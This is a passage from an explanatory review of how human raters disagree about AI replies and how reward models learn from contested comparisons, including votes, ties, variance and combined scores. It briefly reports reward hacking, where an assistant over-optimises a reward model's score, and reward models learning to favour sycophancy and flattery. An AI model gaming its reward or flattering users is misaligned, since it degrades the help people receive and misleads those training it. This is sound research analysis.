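The rubric described every score on every factor. For example, a polite but impersonal reply earned a 2 for empathy, while a 4 required several validating statements. During the 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists discussed the scales and what each score meant, practised on replies from outside the test set and talked about where their scores differed.

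They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Lowest and highest average score among the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 2.13 and 3.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 3.96 and 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 3.94 and 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 3.78 and 4.28 |
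| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 2.94 and 4.19 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 3.69 and 4.42 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 3.51 and 4.20 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.54 and 3.94 |

As with Krippendorff's alpha, differences in raters' strictness alone can lower these figures. The correlation also tends to be low when the replies differ little. Most replies scored near the top of both harm scales, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so small disagreements between raters could easily outweigh the differences between replies.

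The rubric itself may have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries, where alpha was −0.203. A score of 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 describes one that clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. Many replies could fall between these descriptions. For example, a reply might recommend a therapist without diagnosing anything or mentioning that it was written by an AI. In 163 of the 170 cases where the most lenient psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the strictest gave it a 2. This would be expected if each had settled on a different way to score replies that fit neither description.

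The strictest psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder because an assistant can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they could consult. But if the rubric had scored the disclaimer and the referral separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on both scores and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

### Disagreement about the most dangerous cases

The researchers also measured how far the psychiatrists' three scores for each reply lay from their average. The mean distance was 0.598 points where the main risk was supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 where it was supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, so the psychiatrists seldom gave scores at opposite ends of the scale, even in the categories where they disagreed most.

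The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it could be very small, since its confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256. The paper states that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for replies that risk reinforcing hallucinations. It's fair to conclude that agreement was worst on some of the most dangerous topics, where a developer would most want to rely on experts.

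In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

- **Safety first.** The most lenient psychiatrist began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it missed a chance to do more.
- **Keeping the person engaged.** The second, as described earlier, put empathy and practical next steps first.
- **Cultural context.** The strictest stressed that a reply suited to one community could be completely wrong for another, and marked replies down when they ignored this.

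These approaches fit only some of the scores. The psychiatrist with the strictest average gave the highest scores on both harm factors, and under the published rubric high scores mean little or no harm. The researchers interpret them the opposite way, as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. If the rubric is right, this psychiatrist held a different but still coherent opinion, that the replies were quite safe but too impersonal and too vague about being written by an AI.

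The psychiatrists also seem to have differed in how separately they judged each quality. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for one of them, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third. The first may have let a general impression of each reply guide both scores. The third gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, which would keep the correlation low regardless of how they related the two qualities.

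Raters may also disagree because they imagine different users, which has little to do with clinical philosophy. The second psychiatrist said in an interview that the same reply could help one patient and harm another, so a rater has to imagine who is reading it. In the café case, a rater who pictures a cautious person who has planned for years may think B's bluntness is fine, while one who pictures somebody in despair may want A's warmth. They could agree entirely if they knew more about the user.

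Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that agreement would require some of them to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy, and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. Their argument is convincing about what an AI should disclose in general, but less so about gaps in the rubric or missing information about the user, which the researchers could fix and test again. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would have appeared if one psychiatrist had scored everything twice.

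### Raters' own empathy and background

With three psychiatrists, it is hard to separate a general pattern from individual habits. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, looked for patterns among roughly 200 people, mostly from the United Kingdom. The participants had compared AI replies to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short yourself. They made more than 1,300 comparisons of replies from nine models, all since replaced, and explained their choices.

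Participants filled in a questionnaire on cognitive empathy (understanding what other people feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings). The researchers split them at the median score for each kind and for empathy overall, then ranked the models separately for each group.

High-empathy groups consistently ranked Meta's Llama 3 70B first or second, although it came fifth among all participants. Low-empathy groups ranked Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B first or second. People called Llama emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen in 58% of its. The researchers conclude that people with more affective empathy tend to prefer emotional validation, while people with less empathy tend to prefer straightforward practical answers.

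Llama was popular with high-empathy raters even though it used fewer emotion words than any of the other eight models. In a sample reply, it spent nearly half the text telling the user that their feelings were valid before it gave any advice. GPT-4o briefly acknowledged the difficulty, then gave a numbered list. If that sample is typical, empathetic raters may respond more to acknowledgement than to emotional language. Acknowledgement need not conflict with honesty. For example, Reply C in the café case acknowledges the layoff and still gives the arithmetic.

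The rankings are less certain than they look. Every model was compared with the same reference model, so if the 1,300 comparisons were spread evenly over the other eight, each would have about 160, or 80 from each half of the participants. A win rate based on 80 comparisons has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is enough to move a model several places if the others are close.

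The comparison between countries is weaker still. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by as much as seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 participants were American. The paper at one point calls the British the more empathetic group and cites their higher ranking of Llama as part of the pattern. But in its table of questionnaire scores, the Americans score higher on both kinds of empathy, so the country comparison counts against the pattern. Women had higher empathy scores than men and tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower, as the researchers expected.

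Raters' own empathy probably influences which replies they like. This dataset can't show whether it also makes them more willing to give up honesty, because the models differed in many ways at once and the dilemmas mostly call for advice rather than facts that a reply could get wrong. A more informative study would give the same questionnaire to people choosing between A and B, and then between B and C. If empathetic raters choose A over B but also prefer C to B, they may want acknowledgement and have no objection to the arithmetic.

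### Whether a rating expresses a settled preference

So far we have assumed that each rater has a steady preference. Suppose instead that all raters have the same unsteady preference, and each picks B over A 80% of the time. A rater who makes the comparison twice will then make the same choice 68% of the time. Two different raters will also agree 68% of the time, so their disagreement isn't evidence of any difference between them.

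Inconsistent choices by individual raters could produce the agreement rates that developers publish, even if all the raters held the same values. Agreement was 72.6% among InstructGPT's raters and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. These rates are close to the 68% at which participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices. The projects used different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement inconsistency may explain. Few preference datasets include the repeated comparisons needed to rule this explanation out.

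Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into why people's answers change. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same survey question months apart, their answers on some issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, which later researchers attributed to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the pattern of answers.

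Other research found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever stands out at the time. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater might pick A on Monday, when the layoff in the café message stands out, and B on Friday, when the rent does. This rater cares about both but has no fixed way of weighing them.

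Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types, and illustrate them with people in the PRISM dataset who gave the same reply different scores out of 100:

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | A standard greeting in answer to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
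| Measurement artifact: the score reflects a problem with the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, perhaps not yet firm | The reply about leaders of insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training and preserve real differences |

The 44 cases are all those in which a person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart, so they can't show how common each type is among all ratings. They also contain little about values, since 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar messages and only four involved ethical or political questions. The researchers classified three of those four as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

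The classification depends on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge. They asked whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content, so changed scores for a greeting were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. But a greeting's score might also depend on what the rater compared it with, since people in PRISM often scored several models' replies to the same message.

### How often people contradict themselves

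In the study, the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores (again, at least 15 points apart) on 56.4% of the similar pairs they had rated. This figure is hard to interpret, and it may not mean that a typical person contradicts themselves more often than not.

In the same table, only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) have conflicting scores. The much higher median seems to come from a larger pool of pairs. In a separate check using the same threshold for prompt similarity, the researchers found about 43,900 pairs, 54.9% of them conflicting. If those pairs match only on the prompt, many will contain different replies to the same message, and a rater should score a good reply and a bad one differently. Even among the 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had identical replies.

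Some raters in PRISM changed their minds about the same text, but the 56.4% figure doesn't measure how often this happened. A much better measure would be the share of all repeated, identical replies that received conflicting scores.

The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

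Some of these differences may be reasonable. The first reactor request involves ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. The second request's average score was 15 points lower, so participants as a group seem to have seen a difference that the researchers did not. The two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs had the same average score, and only 5% of people scored them more than 30 points apart.

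### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why people give a greeting 10 one day and 100 another. They report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. Age, education, politics and other characteristics barely predicted which PluriHarms raters would be inconsistent. Inconsistency also varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of obviously bad raters.

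These answers show that a few people who never read the replies can't be causing the whole problem, but raters could still have brief lapses of attention. Most people will pass an attention check and still click through a greeting without thinking, and we would expect that to happen with dull content. A high score for a reply that only repeats the user's words also looks like a lapse, and the researchers interpret it that way.

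The distinction makes little practical difference for greetings, because a developer learns nothing about values from either a lapse or a non-attitude. It matters more for constructed preferences. A rater who is torn over the café replies may read both carefully every time and still switch. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one reply in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth learning from. Dismissing such a rater as careless would remove evidence that the choice is hard.

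### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half.

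According to the appendix, keeping only the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts, or about 11%. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the total for both filters, or 28 prompts. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, so the effect of consistency itself is probably smaller than 11%.

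The more consistent half also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise. But the way they measured consistency could partly explain the gap. They grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across prompts picked at random. By this measure, someone who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones counts as less consistent than someone who gives them all about the same score.

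In their own wording test, the researchers expected people to see a request for pupils' personal details as more harmful than a question about how the same school records grades, so the right answer in that test was to score the two far apart. If both requests fall under privacy, the same scores make a rater look inconsistent in the filtering analysis. Removing such raters would reduce variation in the dataset, but it would also give more influence to people who condemn a whole topic than to people who judge each request on its details.

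## What a reward model learns from contested comparisons

Even after a developer removes unreliable raters, careful raters still disagree on some comparisons. Some developers keep every vote as training data, while others keep only the majority's choice, which removes the difference between a narrow win and a unanimous one.

### From votes to a score gap

Suppose five raters compare replies A and B in the café case, and three of them pick B. If the developer keeps all five votes, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model predicts that 60% of raters will pick B. The score gap that gives this prediction is the natural logarithm of the odds:

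r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the developer keeps only the majority label, they record this comparison as "B preferred", just as they would after a 5–0 vote. The best prediction for that label is 100%, which no finite gap can reach, so every training step on it widens the gap. At a gap of 2, the model predicts that 88% of raters will pick B. That is too high for the full votes, so another step on them would narrow the gap, while a step on the majority label would widen it further.

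In practice the gap stays finite, because developers stop training and the model also has to fit similar comparisons elsewhere in the data. Suppose the dataset contains many conversations like the café one, and 60% of all raters favour the blunt reply each time. Panels of five would then produce a majority for the blunt reply in about 68% of comparisons, which implies a gap of 0.77. With panels of 25, the figures would be about 85% and 1.7. With a single rater per comparison, 60% of the labels would favour the blunt reply and the gap would be about right. A developer who collects more votes but keeps only the majority label can therefore end up with a worse measure of how divided people are.

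*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained the same models on vote shares and on majority labels. Majority labels produced larger gaps, as the calculation predicts. Neither kind of label consistently gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a small Llama model, majority labels did better on the MultiPref data (75.9% against 71.7%) and worse on HelpSteer3 (77.7% against 79.4%).

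The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train an assistant. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the quality of the assistant's replies soon fell, which they attribute to reward hacking, or over-optimising for the score. However, they measured quality with another reward model, so this isn't direct evidence of how people would rate the replies.

When raters split evenly, one score per reply can't show whether A and B are interchangeable or whether each would badly disappoint half of the users. If ten raters split 5–5, the gap in scores that best fits their votes is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The gap is the same whether the raters strongly disagreed or had no preference and picked at random.

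### Slight and strong preferences count the same

Votes also leave out how much each rater cares. Suppose that six of ten raters slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B:

| Group | Raters | Value of A to each | Value of B to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly prefer A | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer B | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total value | | 6 | 20 |

A wins the vote 6–4, so the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher, even though B has more than three times the total value. The result would be the same if the four raters who chose B valued it at 500. In the café case, the six who chose A might find it mildly cheering, while the other four think it could cost someone their savings.

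Adding up the values assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which no rating scale can guarantee. It would also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Still, a developer who records only votes cannot tell that the minority cares much more.

MultiPref records whether each preference is slight or significant, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this information helps. Its method ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two replies' scores when the preference is stronger. Using the raters' stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength instead improved it by 3.0 points.

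Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's reports of how strongly they prefer a reply are noisy, and that the method could use only rankings that contained both labels. Agreement among raters may be a cleaner signal, but it measures how many people prefer a reply, not how strongly they prefer it. In the example above, the preference for A would count as weak, however strongly four raters felt.

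### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

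Siththaranjan and colleagues call the applicants' income hidden context, meaning something that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. A rater's identity is usually hidden context too, and so are the rater's instructions when a developer combines data from different projects.

The researchers prove that, under hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is essentially its average winning percentage against all the other replies. With only two replies, the one the majority prefers has the higher count, but adding a third reply can change that.

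Suppose reply D gives the same warning as B but also calls the user foolish. The six raters who prefer A rank the replies A, B, D. The other four rank them B, D, A, because they would rather the user got a rude warning than none.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against D | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (warm praise) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (blunt warning) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
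| D (rude warning) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons, B scores about 0.31 higher than A. The model predicts that 58% of raters will pick B over A, although 60% of them pick A. B scores higher because every rater prefers it to D.

The Borda count reflects some strength of feeling, since it matters that four raters put A last. But it depends on which other replies are in the dataset, so A comes first again if the developer removes D. Raters can also manipulate it. If the other six raters claimed to prefer D to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

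The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real datasets often contain only two replies to each prompt, so the ranking also depends on how the model generalises from one prompt to another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even with hidden context, the model orders replies by their average value to raters if people's opinions vary in the same way around every reply's average. Value conflicts are likely to break this condition, because people may disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about C. In general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. The researchers also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so recovering the averages wouldn't settle what a developer should do.

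They tested a real case of hidden context with the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The team trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then measured how often each model gave a higher score to a harmful reply than to a safe one, using prompts designed to trick an assistant:

| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Picks the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
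| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had to use one score for two different questions. It settled on a compromise that nobody had chosen.

### Divided and agreed comparisons get similar scores

*Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models score two replies about as far apart when raters disagree on which is better as when they agree. A model could at least narrow that gap when raters disagree. The researchers trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every rater's label as a separate example, and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. The finding held for both ways of using the labels.

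The models weren't good at recognising ties either. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the reply it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 66% even when most raters had called a tie.

Keeping every vote didn't solve the problem. A 3–2 vote should produce a small gap in scores, but the model has no votes for a new comparison and has to use the text to predict how raters would split. If longer replies usually win, for instance, it may score a long reply well above a short one even when raters would disagree about that pair.

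### Predicting a spread as well as a score

The researchers' alternative predicts each reply's average value to raters (the mean) and how much raters differ about it (the variance). The difference in value between two replies follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the raters' actual verdicts.

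Suppose A and B have the same mean. The predicted verdicts still depend on the spread, given here as the standard deviation of the difference:

| Spread | Tie | Slight preference for either | Significant preference for either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The first row looks like shared indifference and the second like firm disagreement, but an ordinary reward model would give the two replies equal scores in both cases. Raters who felt torn between the replies would still look indifferent.

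*Diverging Preferences* uses a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model detects divided comparisons. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divided comparison as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and variance | 0.549 | 0.573 |
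| New mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The new model was also about as accurate as the ordinary one at predicting raters' preferences (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). The earlier version, which doesn't account for ties or strength of preference, was 53.3% accurate.

These are real improvements, but an AUROC of 0.615 is still low. A developer could use such a model to decide which comparisons to send to more raters, but not to conclude that people disagree about a particular one. A developer also can't tell from a high variance why raters disagree, and much of the disagreement in these datasets is about length or format.

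Strength labels matter here because votes alone can't determine the variance. If 60% of raters prefer B, the means could be 0.25 apart with a spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted vote unchanged. *Diverging Preferences* sets the scale by fixing the boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant ones.

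Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. If the lower threshold is 0 and the higher one is 1, a reply that 60% of people place above the lower threshold and 40% place above the higher one has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2. If the figures are 93% and 7%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 0.3.

On MultiPref, anchors raised the mean-and-variance model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the anchor labels came from another reward model or a DeepSeek language model, so some of the improvement may reflect those systems' earlier training. One automated grade per reply also contains no information about how people differ, so developers would need several people to grade the same reply to learn that.

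A developer can also use the spread to penalise divisive replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a variant that predicts a full distribution of values for each reply, and scored the reply by a value near the bottom of that distribution. The harmful reply then scored higher on 13.4% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Fang and colleagues also selected better replies when they penalised spread.

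In the café case, this approach would probably favour C, because some raters strongly dislike A and others strongly dislike B. It could also favour a vague reply that nobody minds over an unwelcome truth that divides raters, so the penalty is safer when one of the replies is both kind and honest.

### Automated judges on divided comparisons

Developers often use a language model as an automated judge in place of human raters, especially to evaluate finished assistants. *Diverging Preferences* gave such a judge comparisons from both datasets and counted how often it named a winner:

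| Human verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when raters disagreed, except when they had significant preferences for opposite replies.

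A single human rater would also usually name a winner, so decisiveness isn't a fault in itself. But if a developer treats one judge's verdicts as everybody's view, any consistent leaning counts against every assistant that takes the other side. When raters disagreed about whether an assistant should answer a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

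When a request was unclear, the reward model also favored replies that covered several interpretations. These scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while replies that asked what the user meant scored 6.94. An assistant that asked the café user whether they wanted a business assessment or encouragement might score lower, even if many users would welcome the question.

### Adding ties to the formula

Developers can also use contested comparisons by training the reward model to predict ties. The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so developers often discard comparisons without a clear winner, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two older statistical models that add a tie as a third outcome. Both models use d, the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, and ν, which controls how common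 ties are.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that raters can't perceive small differences and call a tie when the difference falls below a threshold:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν e^−d)

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν e^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the odds of A against B the same as in Bradley-Terry and adds ties alongside them:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2ν e^−d/2)

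P(tie) = 2ν e^−d/2 / (1 + e^−d + 2ν e^−d/2)

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good replies tie half the time:

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

The effect of dropping ties depends on which model the raters follow. If the true gap is 2, the gap estimated from the remaining votes is still 2 under Davidson but about 2.8 under Rao-Kupper, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and proposes a correction, but had no preference data with ties labelled by people.

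Chen and colleagues added both models to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely the assistant has become to write it since training began. Training moves the scores of two compared replies further apart when one clearly wins and closer together when they tie.

In the translation experiments, the team generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear comparison, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Ordinary DPO did worse when the training data included ties in which one translation was nominally the winner. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO did about as well with ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and they changed the assistant less.

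An assistant trained only on clear wins, with ties discarded, usually gave one of two tied translations a probability close to 100% of being the better one. On new tied pairs, its score gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. A model that has never trained on ties may therefore score one reply far above another when people have no preference between them.

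*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a similar loss to train a reward model for generated video. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often left sizeable score gaps between tied videos, and the tie loss brought those gaps close to zero.

Near-identical translations should have nearly equal scores, but when people are divided over A and B, pulling the scores together hides the conflict. Both models also use one value of ν for every comparison, so at a gap of zero they predict ties from half the raters, whether the raters are indifferent or firmly opposed. The best gap is zero both when all ten raters call a tie and when they split 5–5 without ties. A developer could let ν vary between comparisons and set it low where people usually take sides, so that the models predict fewer ties there.

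Both models also assume that ties become rarer as the gap grows. The Chatbot Arena data that Tang and colleagues studied barely fit this pattern, since ties were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual among the most mismatched tenth of pairs. But those gaps are between chatbots' overall ratings, so the assumption may still hold for individual replies.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and turns graded verdicts into fractions, so "slightly better" might become a target of 70%. This uses information that a plain choice would discard, but it can make a mild preference that all raters share look the same as a firm disagreement. If ten raters all call B slightly better, the target is 70%, and if seven firmly prefer B and three firmly prefer A, the share of votes is also 70%. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 between the two replies in both cases.

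Reward training can pick up features, such as length or sycophancy, that predict raters' choices without making a reply better. In the newest approach, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use ties to teach a model to ignore such features. They take a preferred reply, change one of these features while keeping the substance the same, and train on the pair with each version as the winner half the time. If the two versions differ only in length, the model learns to give length less weight.

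A pair has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so the team selects the pairs with the largest score gaps. In their experiments, this selection reduced the model's reliance on such features about as much as choosing pairs at random, but with fewer pairs.

Moya and colleagues state that the method assumes the two replies are equally good in substance, which A and B are not. If a developer added A and B to the pool because raters had tied, and the model already scored B much higher, the selection rule would be likely to pick that pair. Training would then weaken the model's preference for B's qualities, including its honesty about the rent. Even with an artificial tie, if removing flattery from a reply also removes "losing a job is hard", the model learns to give no credit for acknowledging the user's situation.

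### Replies that most people would accept

All of these methods start by asking which reply is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked people in Malaysia whether each reply was acceptable. Even the date of independence has two defensible answers there: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The final data came from 20 participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people saw three replies from different language models, marked each reply as acceptable or not, and briefly explained why. They could accept all three replies or none.

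Participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted reply to each of those 85 prompts would discard at least one other reply with majority support. Doing so for all 107 prompts would discard 339 of the 625 acceptances (54%), by the team's counts.

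One example prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a practical reply about corporate norms, and two also accepted a reply that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. A majority label would mark the second reply as the loser, although most participants were satisfied with it.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce, given that participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had scattered those acceptances at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The figure shows that people were often willing to accept several replies, but not that they shared particular cultural perspectives. Their written explanations are better evidence of that, though the published examples are only illustrations.

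Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner changes which reply seems most popular. The first reply in each set won 57 prompts and the second won 36, even though the second received more acceptances overall (220 to 212). But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking rule could account for much of the difference.

The study didn't train a reward model, and training one wouldn't necessarily mean discarding every reply except the winner. If the developer keeps all the votes, a reply that comes a close second still gets a high score. Developers lose the most information when they train on majority labels or keep only the top reply.

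Asking raters whether each reply is acceptable could still help with the café case. Raters who are indifferent between A and B would usually accept both or reject both, while raters who firmly disagree would often accept one and reject the other. The answers would therefore distinguish two groups that produce the same score gap. Asking about C as well would show whether both sides would accept it, which a vote between A and B cannot show.

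## Training and steering with a separate score for each quality

A reward model that gives each reply one score mixes empathy with honesty before anyone uses that score. A developer can instead keep a separate score for each attribute and decide later how to combine them. A business planning tool and a service for bereaved people could then use the same scores but weigh them differently.

Somebody still has to choose the rule for combining the scores, and different rules can pick different replies from identical scores.

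### Weighted sums and strict orders

Ines and Paul combine their scores with a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for tone but risky for safety. Suppose someone asks whether they can stop taking a prescribed drug. One reply scores 0.2 for safety and 1 for warmth, and another scores 1 for safety and 0.3 for warmth. If safety has 40% of the weight, the dangerous reply wins by 0.68 to 0.58. Raising the weight to 50% fixes this comparison, but a reply that scores 0.6 for safety and 1 for warmth would still beat the safe one, by 0.80 to 0.65.

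A strict order, often called lexicographic, ranks replies by one attribute and uses the others only to break ties. If safety comes first, warmth counts only between equally safe replies. Taken literally, this is too rigid, since a reply that scores 0.91 for safety would beat one that scores 0.90, even if it were much colder. A more practical version excludes replies below a minimum safety score and ranks the rest by a weighted sum. The developer has to choose that minimum, and the rule depends on accurate safety scores.

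The same rule can also put honesty first. A minimum honesty score would exclude reply A in the café case even for a user who put 90% of the weight on empathy.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, falls between the two. Banerjee and colleagues summarise it in an appendix to their ProSocialAlign paper. People label each reply as safe or harmful, and a separate cost model learns to predict those labels. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, some harmful replies can get through if the others are safe enough.

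Weighted sums have another limitation, which has nothing to do with safety. Suppose reply C is a vaguer version of the one in the café case, with a little sympathy and a hint about the rent:

| Reply | Empathy | Honesty | Total, 70% on empathy | Total, 50% on empathy | Total, 30% on empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
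| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

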